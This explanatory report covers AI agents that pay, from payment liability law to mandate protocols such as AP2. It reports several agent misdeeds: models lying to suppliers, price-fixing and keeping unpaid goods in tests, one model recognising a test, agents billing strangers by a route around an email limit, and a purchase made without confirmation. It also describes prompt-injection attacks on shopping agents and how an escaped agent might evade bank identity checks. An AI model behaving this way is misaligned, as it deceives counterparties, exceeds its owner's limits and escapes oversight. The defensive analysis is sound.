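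Who bears the loss can depend heavily on the security procedure the customer chose. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a thief used malware to send $440,000 from a company's account. The company had declined the bank's offer of a system in which one employee enters a payment and another approves it, and an appeals court left the company with the loss. A bakery that turns off human approval so that its agent can pay at night takes a similar risk.

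In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves took more than $588,000 from a builder over several days. The bank's system had flagged the payments as unusually risky, but nobody reviewed them or told the customer. The court found the bank's procedure commercially unreasonable. A bank that knows AI agents use its business accounts, but checks identity only at login, might face the same criticism.

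Article 4A also lets a bank pay by account number alone if it doesn't know that the name and number belong to different people. If a forged invoice gives the name "Valley Flour" and a thief's account number, the money can go to the thief, and the bakery usually can't hold the bank liable.

A written limit is therefore valuable, because the bank must prove that it complied with any written agreement or instruction restricting the orders it may accept. If the bank had agreed to send no more than $500 a day and sent $3,000 to a thief, it couldn't rely on the security procedure to make the bakery bear the loss. The bakery should object quickly, because it can lose the interest on a refund after at most 90 days and the refund itself after a year, and banks' contracts often try to shorten that year.

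Credit cards are safer for a small firm. The $50 limit on liability for unauthorised use also applies to business cards, although an issuer that supplies cards for ten or more employees can agree on different terms with the company. The limit doesn't apply when an agent overspends.

### Contracts made by electronic agents

A customer may still owe the seller after the bank refunds a payment. That depends on contract law, particularly the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted. The act, written in 1999, defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a human reviewing each step, and modern AI agents easily fit that definition.

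Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about their actions or read the terms. Suppose the bakery owner asks her AI agent to order five apples and it orders 500 from an online grocer. The lack of human review doesn't invalidate the order, and the grocer can treat it as hers.

Section 10 lets an individual cancel a transaction if she made an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent and the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must not have used the goods, and she must promptly tell the other party about the error and follow its reasonable instructions for returning them. If the owner typed "500" herself on a site with no confirmation page, she could cancel the order, and the grocer's terms couldn't remove that right.

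Her right to cancel is less clear if her AI agent typed the number, because the section refers to an error "made by the individual". She might argue that the agent is her tool, so its error is hers. Even if that argument succeeded, the grocer would say she had a chance to correct the number on the order review page that most shops show, although only her agent saw the page.

If section 10 doesn't help, the ordinary law of mistake applies. A court is more likely to cancel an order if the seller knew or should have known it was wrong. That is plausible if 500 apples were going to a one-bedroom flat, but not if 12 were going to a family.

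Businesses can use another part of section 10. If the bakery and its flour supplier agree to confirm any order above $1,000 and the supplier skips the confirmation, the bakery may cancel a mistaken order if confirming it would have caught the mistake.

### Strong customer authentication in the EU and the UK

European law relies more on checking the payer before the money moves. The EU's second Payment Services Directive of 2015 normally requires banks to apply strong customer authentication to online payments that the payer starts. The payer must supply at least two of three kinds of proof: something only she knows, such as a password; something only she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as her fingerprint. The UK kept much the same rules after leaving the EU.

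An AI agent on a remote server has no fingerprint and doesn't have the customer's phone. She could give it her password and forward the security codes, and the bank's system might accept them. But the password would then no longer be something only she knows, and customers have a legal duty to keep these credentials safe.

Each code must also be tied to a particular amount and payee, and the payer must be able to see both. An agent approved to pay €120 to a flour supplier can't use the same code to pay €1,200, or to pay someone else. The rule would stop many of the mistakes described above, but it requires a human to be available for each payment.

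The exemptions let agents make some payments without the check. Banks may skip it for online payments of up to €30, within a running limit of €100 or five payments in a row. They may also skip it for payees on a customer-approved list, and for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. Card payments that a seller starts under an earlier agreement are outside the requirement, provided the customer passed the check when she signed up. An agent that reorders flour from one approved supplier could work within these exemptions, but one that shops around mostly couldn't.

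Banks have a financial reason not to use the exemptions freely. If a payment was unauthorised and the bank didn't require strong authentication, the customer bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently.

In other cases, the bank must generally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK if someone used a lost or stolen card or login, and bears the whole loss if they were grossly negligent with their credentials. It is unsettled whether giving a password to an AI agent is gross negligence, and the answer could reasonably differ between a well-known service and a program from an unknown developer. American consumers don't face this question, because negligence doesn't affect the limits on their liability.

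The UK has gone further on scams. Since October 2024, banks and payment firms have had to reimburse people tricked into sending a bank transfer within the country, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. Businesses with fewer than ten employees generally qualify, so a small British bakery that paid a forged invoice could recover money that an American one would probably lose. The scheme was written for deceived humans, and it is unclear whether it covers an owner whose agent paid a forged invoice she never saw. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, has called for tougher AI rules as agents enter banking.

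## Proving which AI agent is paying and what it was told to do

When an AI agent pays with a valid card number or password, the bank and the shop usually can't tell which software made the request or what the customer told it to do. Since 2025, card networks and technology companies have published several ways to provide evidence of both. They often call this "know your agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks.

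Identifying a paying agent and its instructions takes three separate proofs: which software is making the request, whom it acts for, and what that person has allowed. Suppose ChatGPT sends a shop an order for running shoes. A signature on the request can show that it came from OpenAI's software, but not that any customer wanted shoes. A card token can show whose account will pay, but not what the customer asked for. A signed instruction can show that the customer allowed a purchase of shoes for up to $120, but not which company's software is presenting it.

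### Signed requests

Software can fake its network address and browser details, according to *Securing agentic commerce* by Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, adds a signature that is much harder to fake.

The agent's developer creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. When the agent asks a shop for a page, its software uses the private key to sign a string of text built from parts of the request. As Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes, the shop rebuilds that string from the request it received and checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has altered those parts or signed with a different key. Each signature also has a time limit and works only once, so a thief gains little by copying it.

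According to Visa, the request shows whether the agent is visiting to look at a product or buy it, and can include data that help the shop recognise an existing customer. The agent can also attach payment details, according to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*.

The signature proves only that someone with the developer's key sent the request. A developer might use the same key for millions of customers. If a malicious web page misleads a genuine agent, the agent's next request will still have a valid signature.

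### Card tokens

A payment token is a substitute for a card number. The card network records which card number the token replaces and can refuse the token if it is used outside its permitted conditions. Phone wallets used tokens long before AI agents did.

Mastercard Agent Pay and Visa Intelligent Commerce, both announced in April 2025, adapt tokens for AI agents. Mastercard ties a token to a registered agent, and Visa combines tokens with spending limits and other conditions the cardholder sets. The cardholder normally has to prove her identity before the agent gets a token, which links the agent to a customer a bank has already identified.

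OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. When a shopper in ChatGPT confirms a purchase, OpenAI sends her card details to the shop's payment processor, with a maximum amount, a currency, an expiry time, and identifiers for the shop and the checkout. The processor returns a token for a single payment within those limits. If she buys a $99 pair of shoes with $8 delivery, the token allows one payment of up to $107 to that shop, and a thief couldn't spend it anywhere else. But the token doesn't limit what the shop sells her, so it would still work if the agent put a $99 pair of boots in the cart by mistake.

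Mastercard wants agents to use tokens for the card the customer has chosen, which preserves her rewards, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). This also suits Mastercard, because an agent free to choose might find a cheaper way to pay.

### Mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has permitted an AI agent to buy or pay. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers the amount and the means of payment. It goes to the shop's payment processor, the user's wallet (the service that holds their card details) and sometimes the card network.

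A closed mandate authorises one particular purchase, while an open mandate sets limits within which the agent can choose a purchase later. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user approves either kind on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code without an AI model. This could be a bank's app, a phone's wallet or a separate part of the agent's own app. The agent drafts the mandate but can't approve it for the user.

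Suppose a customer tells her agent on Monday to "buy running shoes under $120 by Friday". The agent must turn her words into conditions that a computer can check.

| Her words | What the mandate can contain | What she may have meant |
|---|---|---|
| "running shoes" | A list of acceptable product numbers and a quantity | A particular kind of shoe, such as one for trails |
| "under $120" | A maximum payment | $120 before delivery and tax |
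| "by Friday" | A last date for the payment | Delivery by Friday |

The payment limit applies to the total, so the wallet would reject a $115 pair of shoes with $9 delivery. Version 0.2 has no standard condition for a delivery date, although developers can add their own. If she needs the shoes for a race on Saturday, the agent could pay on Friday afternoon and satisfy the mandate, but the shoes could arrive after the race.

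Developers must also agree on units. AP2's documentation defines the payment limit in cents, so $120 is written as 12000, but the example below the definition has a limit of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A wallet that read 12000 as dollars would allow a payment of $12,000.

### Who signs what

If the customer is present for the purchase, the agent puts a $99 pair of shoes in the cart, and the shop signs a checkout that lists the shoes and the total. The agent then drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. The trusted surface shows both mandates to the customer. Once she approves them, for example with her fingerprint, the surface signs them with her key.

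Both mandates contain a hash, a short code computed from the shop's checkout document that changes if anyone alters the document. This prevents an attacker from attaching her approval to a different cart. The wallet checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token, and the shop checks the checkout mandate. Once the payment goes through, the shop and its processor each sign a receipt.

If she wants the agent to buy the shoes without her, AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out a longer process:

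1. On Monday, the trusted surface shows her the limits, such as three models in her size, two shops, a maximum of $120 and payment by Friday. She approves them, and the surface signs two open mandates with her key. The mandates include the agent's public key, so other software can't use them.
2. On Thursday, one of the models drops to $110 with delivery. The agent puts it in the cart, and the shop signs the checkout.
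3. The agent signs closed mandates for this purchase with its own key and links them to the open ones.
4. The wallet checks the payment against her limits before it issues a token. The shop checks that its name and the shoes are on her lists.
5. The processor takes the payment, and it and the shop sign receipts.

In this case, she approves the limits on Monday but never sees the final cart. If the shop isn't sure the purchase fits her limits, it can require her to come back and approve it herself.

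The key used to sign a user's mandate in AP2 may not belong to her. Under one arrangement, a bank or other issuer gives her a digital credential, and she signs with the credential's key. AP2 also allows the agent's developer to sign with its own key after she approves the mandate on the developer's screen. If she later complains that the screen showed her something else, the signature can't prove what she saw, because the developer produced both the screen and the signature.

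### Evidence in a dispute

| Party | Records it may be able to supply | What they could show |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Checkout mandate and receipt | She allowed these shoes, or a list that included them |
| Wallet, card network or payment processor | Payment mandate and receipt | She allowed this amount, shop and card |
| Agent's developer | All of these | How the purchase relates to the limits she approved |

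AP2 doesn't list the customer or her card's bank among the parties that may have these records. Unless the bank also runs the wallet, it may have to get the records from someone else. AP2 leaves others to decide how parties retrieve them, how long they keep them and how they resolve disputes.

If the agent pays $180, the customer can point to a signed limit that the wallet should have enforced, which is much better evidence than her memory of a chat with the agent. If the shop sends sandals, its own signed checkout shows what it agreed to sell. If she denies approving anything, the signature would help a US bank, which has the burden of proving that a consumer's bank transfer was authorised. Her case is weakest if the agent buys a pair on her list and she decides she doesn't like them.

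An open mandate may not satisfy the EU's rules on strong customer authentication, because it may give only a maximum amount and a choice of shops. A closed mandate that the user approves directly contains the exact amount and payee.

### What a valid signature does not prove

Suppose both approved shops sell the same shoes, one for $75 and the other for $118. Hidden text on a web page persuades the agent that the cheaper shop sells fakes, so it pays $118. Every signature is valid and the agent has stayed within every limit, but the customer has paid $43 too much.

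Signatures also can't show that the agent understood the user. If she wanted road shoes but approved a mandate in which the agent had listed trail shoes, the mandate records the agent's mistake as her choice, and her approval makes it harder for her to object.

AP2 is meant to limit the harm from these failures rather than prevent them. Its documentation "assumes that preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and tells developers to treat every agent and AI model as a potential attacker. Ordinary code outside the model checks the limits, which restricts the harm a manipulated agent can do.

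This is a good answer if the limits are narrow. A manipulated agent can't do much damage with $120 and three pairs of shoes to choose from, but it could waste a lot with $1,000 a month to spend at any of 50 shops. The agent also drafts the limits, so an attacker who reaches it early enough could get his own shop added to the list. The trusted surface would show the customer that shop's name, but she might approve the list without reading it.

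An agent might also use the same open mandate at two shops at once. AP2 forbids this and requires developers to stop the AI model from tampering with the receipts that show whether a mandate has been used. Wallets may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. If both safeguards failed, the agent could make two $110 purchases under a single $120 limit.

Enforcing a spending limit across several purchases requires a running total. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who allows an agent to spend $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases may fit within the limit and the fourth may exceed it, even though the payment credential is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. AP2 can set such a budget, but the wallet or network must add up the earlier payments.

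EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, has proposed a service that would let authorised companies register a customer's instructions to an AI agent and look them up before, during and after a payment. EMVCo (2026) published the draft on September 1 and took comments until the end of the month. EMVCo may also develop "know your agent" features and markers that identify agents' transactions, according to its FAQ.

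### Research on agent identity and delegation

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that anyone dealing with it could use to look up information about it. They thought identifiers were most warranted where AI systems could have a large impact, including in financial transactions. An instance identifier is more precise than a signature made with a key that a developer uses for all its customers. If one session of a popular agent placed fake orders, a shop could block that session and still serve the agent's other users.

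*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) builds on the protocols behind "log in with Google" buttons. One token identifies the human, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and states what the human has authorised the agent to do. This keeps the three proofs separate, and the design could cover tasks other than shopping, such as reading a calendar. The paper also proposes turning instructions in ordinary language into structured permissions that a human can review. AP2 similarly turns "under $120" into a maximum payment, which shows how much meaning the translation can lose.

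*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) covers systems for identifying agents and for detecting and undoing their harmful actions. Chargebacks can already reverse card payments, but instant bank transfers are harder to undo, so a customer whose agent uses them needs stronger checks before the payment.

The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) discusses agents that pass tasks to other agents. If the shoe-buying agent asks another agent to look for discounts, the second agent should get only part of the customer's permission, and the shop should be able to check the whole chain of permissions. Version 0.2 of AP2 leaves this kind of delegation out of scope.

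### Privacy and gatekeeping

AP2 is designed to share as little data as possible. The shop where the agent buys the shoes doesn't need to see which other shops and models the customer approved, and the card network doesn't need to know what she bought. The parties combine the checkout and payment records only if there is a dispute.

Other designs could reveal more about the customer. The customer data in Visa's signed requests can let a shop connect an agent's visit to the customer's existing account. This is convenient for delivery and loyalty points, but she may prefer to compare prices anonymously. A shared service like EMVCo's could hold information about what people intend to buy. Long-lasting agent identifiers would let shops link visits made months apart. Changing the identifiers often would reduce this risk but make it harder to recognise an agent that had caused trouble before.

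The second objection is that a few companies could decide which agents may shop. Shops check Visa's signatures against a registry of agents Visa has approved, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The bakery's owner could run a free AI model on her laptop, but it wouldn't be in the registry. If shops blocked every unregistered agent, hers couldn't buy flour online even with her permission and a valid card. Supporters of a registry can reply that shops already face many malicious bots and can't investigate every developer themselves.

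AP2 can avoid this problem because shops don't have to trust the agent. If the customer has a credential from an issuer the shop trusts, she can use it to authorise any agent, including one she built herself. This seems better for competition than a registry. But banks are likely to issue many of these credentials, and several large US banks blocked outside agents in October 2026. If the agent's developer signs the mandates, shops need a list of trusted developers, which raises the same concern as Visa's registry.

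The companies with the most to gain are also helping to write the standards. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group known for its work on passkeys, announced that it would develop agent standards based on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. It says members from Visa and Mastercard chair its payments group, while members from Amazon, Google and Okta chair its authentication group. A shared standard should still be more open than one controlled by a single card network.

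### What is in use in late 2026

Card tokens are further along than mandates. OpenAI launched purchases through the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, starting with Etsy sellers in the United States. In December 2025, Visa reported that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases started by agents. *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the head of Visa Crypto Labs announced a new version of Visa CLI, the company's wallet for AI agents, on November 22, 2026. Mastercard showed its system for payments between agents in *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* (2026). Even so, PYMNTS reported that merchants and payment processors were still preparing for agents' tokenised purchases in late October.

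The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that AP2 v0.2 has a pre-release version number. Its sample programs use imitation payment providers, so developers can test mandates without moving real money. Shops can also add AP2 to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for exchanging checkout details with agents. If both the shop and the agent's platform support this option, the shop must refuse any purchase without a checkout mandate, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, so a manipulated agent can't avoid the limits by leaving the mandate out. Many companies, including PayPal, have announced support for one or more of these protocols, but the announcements don't show how many real purchases use mandates.

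Merchants may have to support several protocols for some time. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are trying to make their protocols work together (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*).

Nearly all of these systems are for card payments. A payment made with a debit card token draws money from a bank account, but it works only with sellers that accept cards. AP2's payment mandate has a field for a company that starts bank transfers, and one of its examples uses UPI, India's instant payment system. But AP2's documentation still lists real-time bank transfers as a future addition.

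India has gone further in practice. In October 2025, UPI's operator, together with OpenAI and the payments company Razorpay, announced a pilot that lets shoppers pay from their bank accounts inside ChatGPT. It uses a UPI feature that sets money aside in advance for a particular merchant. US banks have no shared signed mandate that lets a customer's agent send money by ACH, wire or instant payment. The bakery's agent might use a card token to buy flour from an online shop, but if the supplier wants its $120 by bank transfer, the owner depends on whatever access her bank allows.

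## How AI agents behave with money, and why access matters for safety

AI agents can now run a simulated shop at a good profit, but they have lost money in most of the real businesses they have run. Dishonest sellers can steer some shopping agents into purchases the customer didn't want.

### Project Vend

In spring 2025, the AI company Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, to have the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers on the office chat service. The shop's net value fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

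The steepest drop came when Claudius bought a batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were about 99% of its customers. It announced that it would stop, but was offering discounts again within days. It did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time, it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up.

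Claudius managed the budget but couldn't make payments itself. It couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs secretly posed as its wholesaler. In the second phase, it could browse suppliers' websites but still couldn't pay, so it had to check with a human before each purchase. Project Vend is therefore good evidence of how a model makes business decisions, but weak evidence of what happens when it pays by itself.

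The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's report on this phase, *Project Vend* (2025), found that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved about eight lenient requests for every one it refused, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. A firm that has one AI agent approve another's payments is likely to have the same problem.

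Customers still managed to trick the shop. When Wall Street Journal journalists tested it with a starting balance of $1,000, the agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke, according to Futurism.

### Simulated businesses

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the average year-end bank balance over several runs.

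The scores below come from the leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 24, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

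According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. The best model earned roughly a quarter of that.

Some models reached their scores dishonestly. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous one had charged about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. In a version of the test where several models compete at one location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about 30 times. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had invented the number. If the bakery's agent lied like this while bargaining with the flour supplier, the bakery would be responsible.

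A model may behave differently if it suspects a test. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, came only 12th on a vending-machine benchmark. It placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. It also recognised the benchmark, recalled the paper about it and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Its score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a real shop. Misconduct by models that thought nobody would be harmed may be a poor guide to their real behaviour for the same reason.

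### Tests with real bank accounts

Several tests in 2026 gave agents working accounts. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model took over a small iPhone app for 24 hours, with $250 in an account at Meow and a $100 virtual card. It spent $99.50 and gained five users but no revenue. Bottleneck Labs puts the full loss at $447.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a larger test. Seven models each received a computer, a Meow account with $300 and the instruction to make as much money as they could. In 72 hours they spent about $360 between them and earned nothing from customers. After Qwen 3.8 reached the limits on its outgoing email, it began sending invoices through Stripe, because Stripe would email the recipients. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Grok 4.5 did the same, billing $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both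 agents and voided the invoices.

The $300 balance limited how much Qwen could spend but not how much it could bill other people. A business whose agent billed strangers using the invoicing functions in PayPal's toolkit could face refunds, complaints and a restricted account, even though customers decide whether to pay. An owner who wants to prevent this needs a list of permitted customers as well as a spending limit.

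In the newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five businesses on November 30. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take card payments, and ran for 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
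| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models. Astra came first because it spent the least. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs thought Astra's view that doing nothing paid best came more from pessimism than from data. Five businesses per model over three days is a small sample, and the ranking favours cautious models. No business lost more than $503 of its $1,000, so the models were poor at earning money but did not recklessly spend everything they had.

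These results probably differ from the simulated ones because Vending-Bench supplies customers who buy if the stock and prices are right, whereas an agent with a new website has to attract its own. The seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs test attracted only 11 genuine visitors.

The three models also handled identity questions differently. Gemini twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Claude refused to do this, calling it "a false statement about identity". Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and asked for human help 21 times. Because models from different developers vary in their willingness to give false details, a bank can't count on an agent to refuse as Claude did.

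### Manipulating agents that shop and pay

A well-behaved agent can still lose money if an attacker controls what it reads. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) tested this with a shopping agent built on AP2, the Google protocol that records a customer's permission in signed mandates. The researchers hid instructions in a product's description, and the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In a separate attack, a malicious user obtained another customer's data in two of ten trials. The study used one model and one shopping task, so it showed that the attacks were possible but not how common they would be.

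Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger study on version 0.2. They tested three attacks in which a dishonest seller controls the text of a listing. The table gives results for the inexpensive Google models that AP2's sample agents use or are due to move to.

| What the seller's text changed | Success rate | Trials | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
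| Whose payment details the agent requested | 90% | 50 | Software that lets the agent look up only the current customer |
| The contents or price of the cart | 56% | 50 | Comparing the cart with the listing the agent saw |
| Which product the agent chose | 73.3% | 90 | Asking the customer to approve the extra cost |

The researchers refined the wording of their attacks over several rounds, so the rates reflect a persistent attacker. The first two defences blocked their attacks without stopping any honest purchases. Attacks that change which product the agent chooses are harder to prevent because the seller's text contains a false claim about the goods, not an instruction. The agent acts on the claim and buys a more expensive product at its listed price, so the signed cart matches the listing.

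How often this attack succeeds depends heavily on the model. It succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time across 17 Google models and 41.1% of the time with GPT-5.5, but only 1.2% of the time with Claude Opus 5. Price and general ability didn't predict which models would resist it, so customers can't protect themselves just by paying for a more capable model.

Louck and colleagues also tried the attack on Google's consumer assistant. The assistant rejected the false claim in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but accepted it in all 12 trials after reading it on a web page. The protection apparently covered what users type, but a shopping agent gets most of its information from websites.

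Asking the customer to approve any product more expensive than the cheapest suitable one caught all 68 manipulated carts in the test. It also interrupted 16 of 24 honest purchases, but none of the eight where the customer had given a budget. AP2's list of approved payees stopped all 634 redirected payments, and its maximum amount stopped all 534 inflated prices. Neither limit would catch an unwanted extra that left the total unchanged. One of AP2's two sample shopping agents leaves these limits blank, so a developer who copies it gets none of this protection.

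These studies tested sample software and did not measure losses by real shoppers. For *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found no complete public AP2 service to examine, so they built their own. They identified 48 threats and rated eight of them high in at least one setup.

Attack success rates outside AP2 also vary widely. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites tests in which prompt injection succeeded in 10.7% to 29.6% of cases against three leading models from early 2026. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), attackers tried to talk customer-service agents into giving them money or benefits. Their highest success rate was about 56%, against airline support.

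Training can reduce the risk. *SecPO* (2026) trained a model on examples of attacks and substantially lowered their success rate. The model still completed 43 of 60 ordinary tasks, the same as before. A check outside the model can catch what training misses. In *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), two Claude models operated a cryptocurrency wallet in 20 trials, 12 of them with planted text. Both ignored a forged invoice but proposed a deposit to a fake service, which a rule-based check refused. The models knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful than usual.

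### Documented cases of unwanted spending

Well-documented cases outside experiments are rare. The best known dates from February 2025, when Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, without asking him. OpenAI acknowledged that the agent should have asked him to confirm the purchase.

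The 2026 Bottleneck Labs test is also well documented, and it affected people who had never agreed to take part. The agents sent 2,797 emails, and one job seeker complained publicly of getting about three a day. But nobody had told the agents not to bill strangers or email job seekers. They went too far in following an instruction with poorly set limits, which is different from transferring money after an owner has forbidden it.

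Other incidents concern the cost of running agents. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) cites a catalogue by Khan of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets. The catalogue's title refers to "token budgets", which limit paid use of an AI model, so the overruns were in computing costs. A bank's payment limits can't prevent these charges, because they build up at the AI company.

The anonymous reports of unauthorised agents inside customers' bank accounts are much weaker evidence than any of these cases.

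### Why safety researchers test whether AI can get money

According to technews (2026), in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, Andon Labs created Vending-Bench to learn when AI systems would be able to acquire resources in the real world on their own. A model with harmful goals could use its earnings to pursue them. Anthropic adds that criminals could use money-making agents to finance their activities, and that more capable AIs might have reason to gather resources without human oversight.

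In 2023, the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, ARC Evals (now METR), tested agents built on GPT-4 and Claude on 12 tasks related to gathering resources, copying themselves and adapting to obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published in April 2025, divided self-replication into obtaining resources, copying a model's files, installing the copy on new computers and keeping it running there. It contained 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the groups, but models struggled with identity checks. By December 2025, the institute had reported that two leading models had success rates above 60% on its self-replication tests.

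Those tests examine separate skills in controlled settings. Agents running real businesses have not yet combined those skills well enough to support themselves. The seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs test used about $2,800 of paid model time in three days, or roughly $133 per agent per day. Claude's five businesses in the December test took in about $140 each over a slightly longer period, before advertising and other costs. At that rate, an agent that had to buy its own computing would soon run out of money.

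AI agents may not keep losing money when they run businesses. By the end of 2025, leading models could run a real vending machine at a profit, although humans did the physical work. Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco and café in Stockholm, which opened under AI management in April 2026, were still losing money in September because of high rent and wages. technews reports that Andon Labs expects both to become profitable as models improve.

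### Whether identity checks would slow an uncontrolled agent

An AI agent that escaped its developer's control and tried to keep itself running would need computing power, and it might need people to do physical work. Both usually cost money. Banks and payment services open accounts only for people and firms they can identify, so their identity checks should slow the agent down. This is the case for treating limits on account access as a safety barrier.

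An agent might run without money by using stolen computing power or servers that somebody else was already paying for, and restricting its access to money would then not stop it. But the owners of hijacked computers can discover the agent and shut it out, whereas a paying customer usually attracts less attention. Having money would therefore make the agent less likely to be shut out, even if it could run for a while without any.

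The agent could also use an account in a stranger's name. This would give it a verified identity, and the bank would have the wrong person on record. Identity checks are weakest if the bank makes them only once. The deception is harder to sustain if the bank monitors payments, asks for new documents or hears from the stranger. Even so, the account could last long enough to pay for a few weeks of computing, so the checks would delay the agent but might not stop it.

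A willing helper is a more serious problem, because the helper can pass the checks honestly. Some people would help for pay, and others out of curiosity or sympathy for the agent. A company with no human owner would also need a person to deal with the bank. The helper could take the money, lose interest or report the agent, and investigators would have someone to question. These possibilities could make the agent easier to stop, but they depend on what the helper does or on someone noticing the payments.

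Cryptocurrency is the clearest way around identity checks, since software can create a wallet without one. An agent could receive coins for its work and spend them with any supplier that accepts them. It would still face identity checks if it needed ordinary money, because regulated exchanges must identify their customers, and most landlords and employers don't use coins. Computing is easier to buy with coins than labour or premises, so an agent that needed only computing could avoid much of the identity barrier, though it would still have to earn the coins.

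Identity checks are the weakest barrier when the agent already has access to its owner's account. The owner passed them long ago, and the bank has no reason to repeat them when the agent makes a payment. Narrow tokens, spending limits and quick notifications give more protection here because they restrict what the agent can do with the owner's money. This situation is also much more common than an escaped agent with no owner.

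These limits work only if they cover the harmful purchase. If the bakery's agent began renting servers with the $500 in its account, the bank would see an identified customer buying an ordinary service. A list of permitted suppliers would block the payment. If the only limit were $200 a day, the agent could rent the servers until the owner read her statement.
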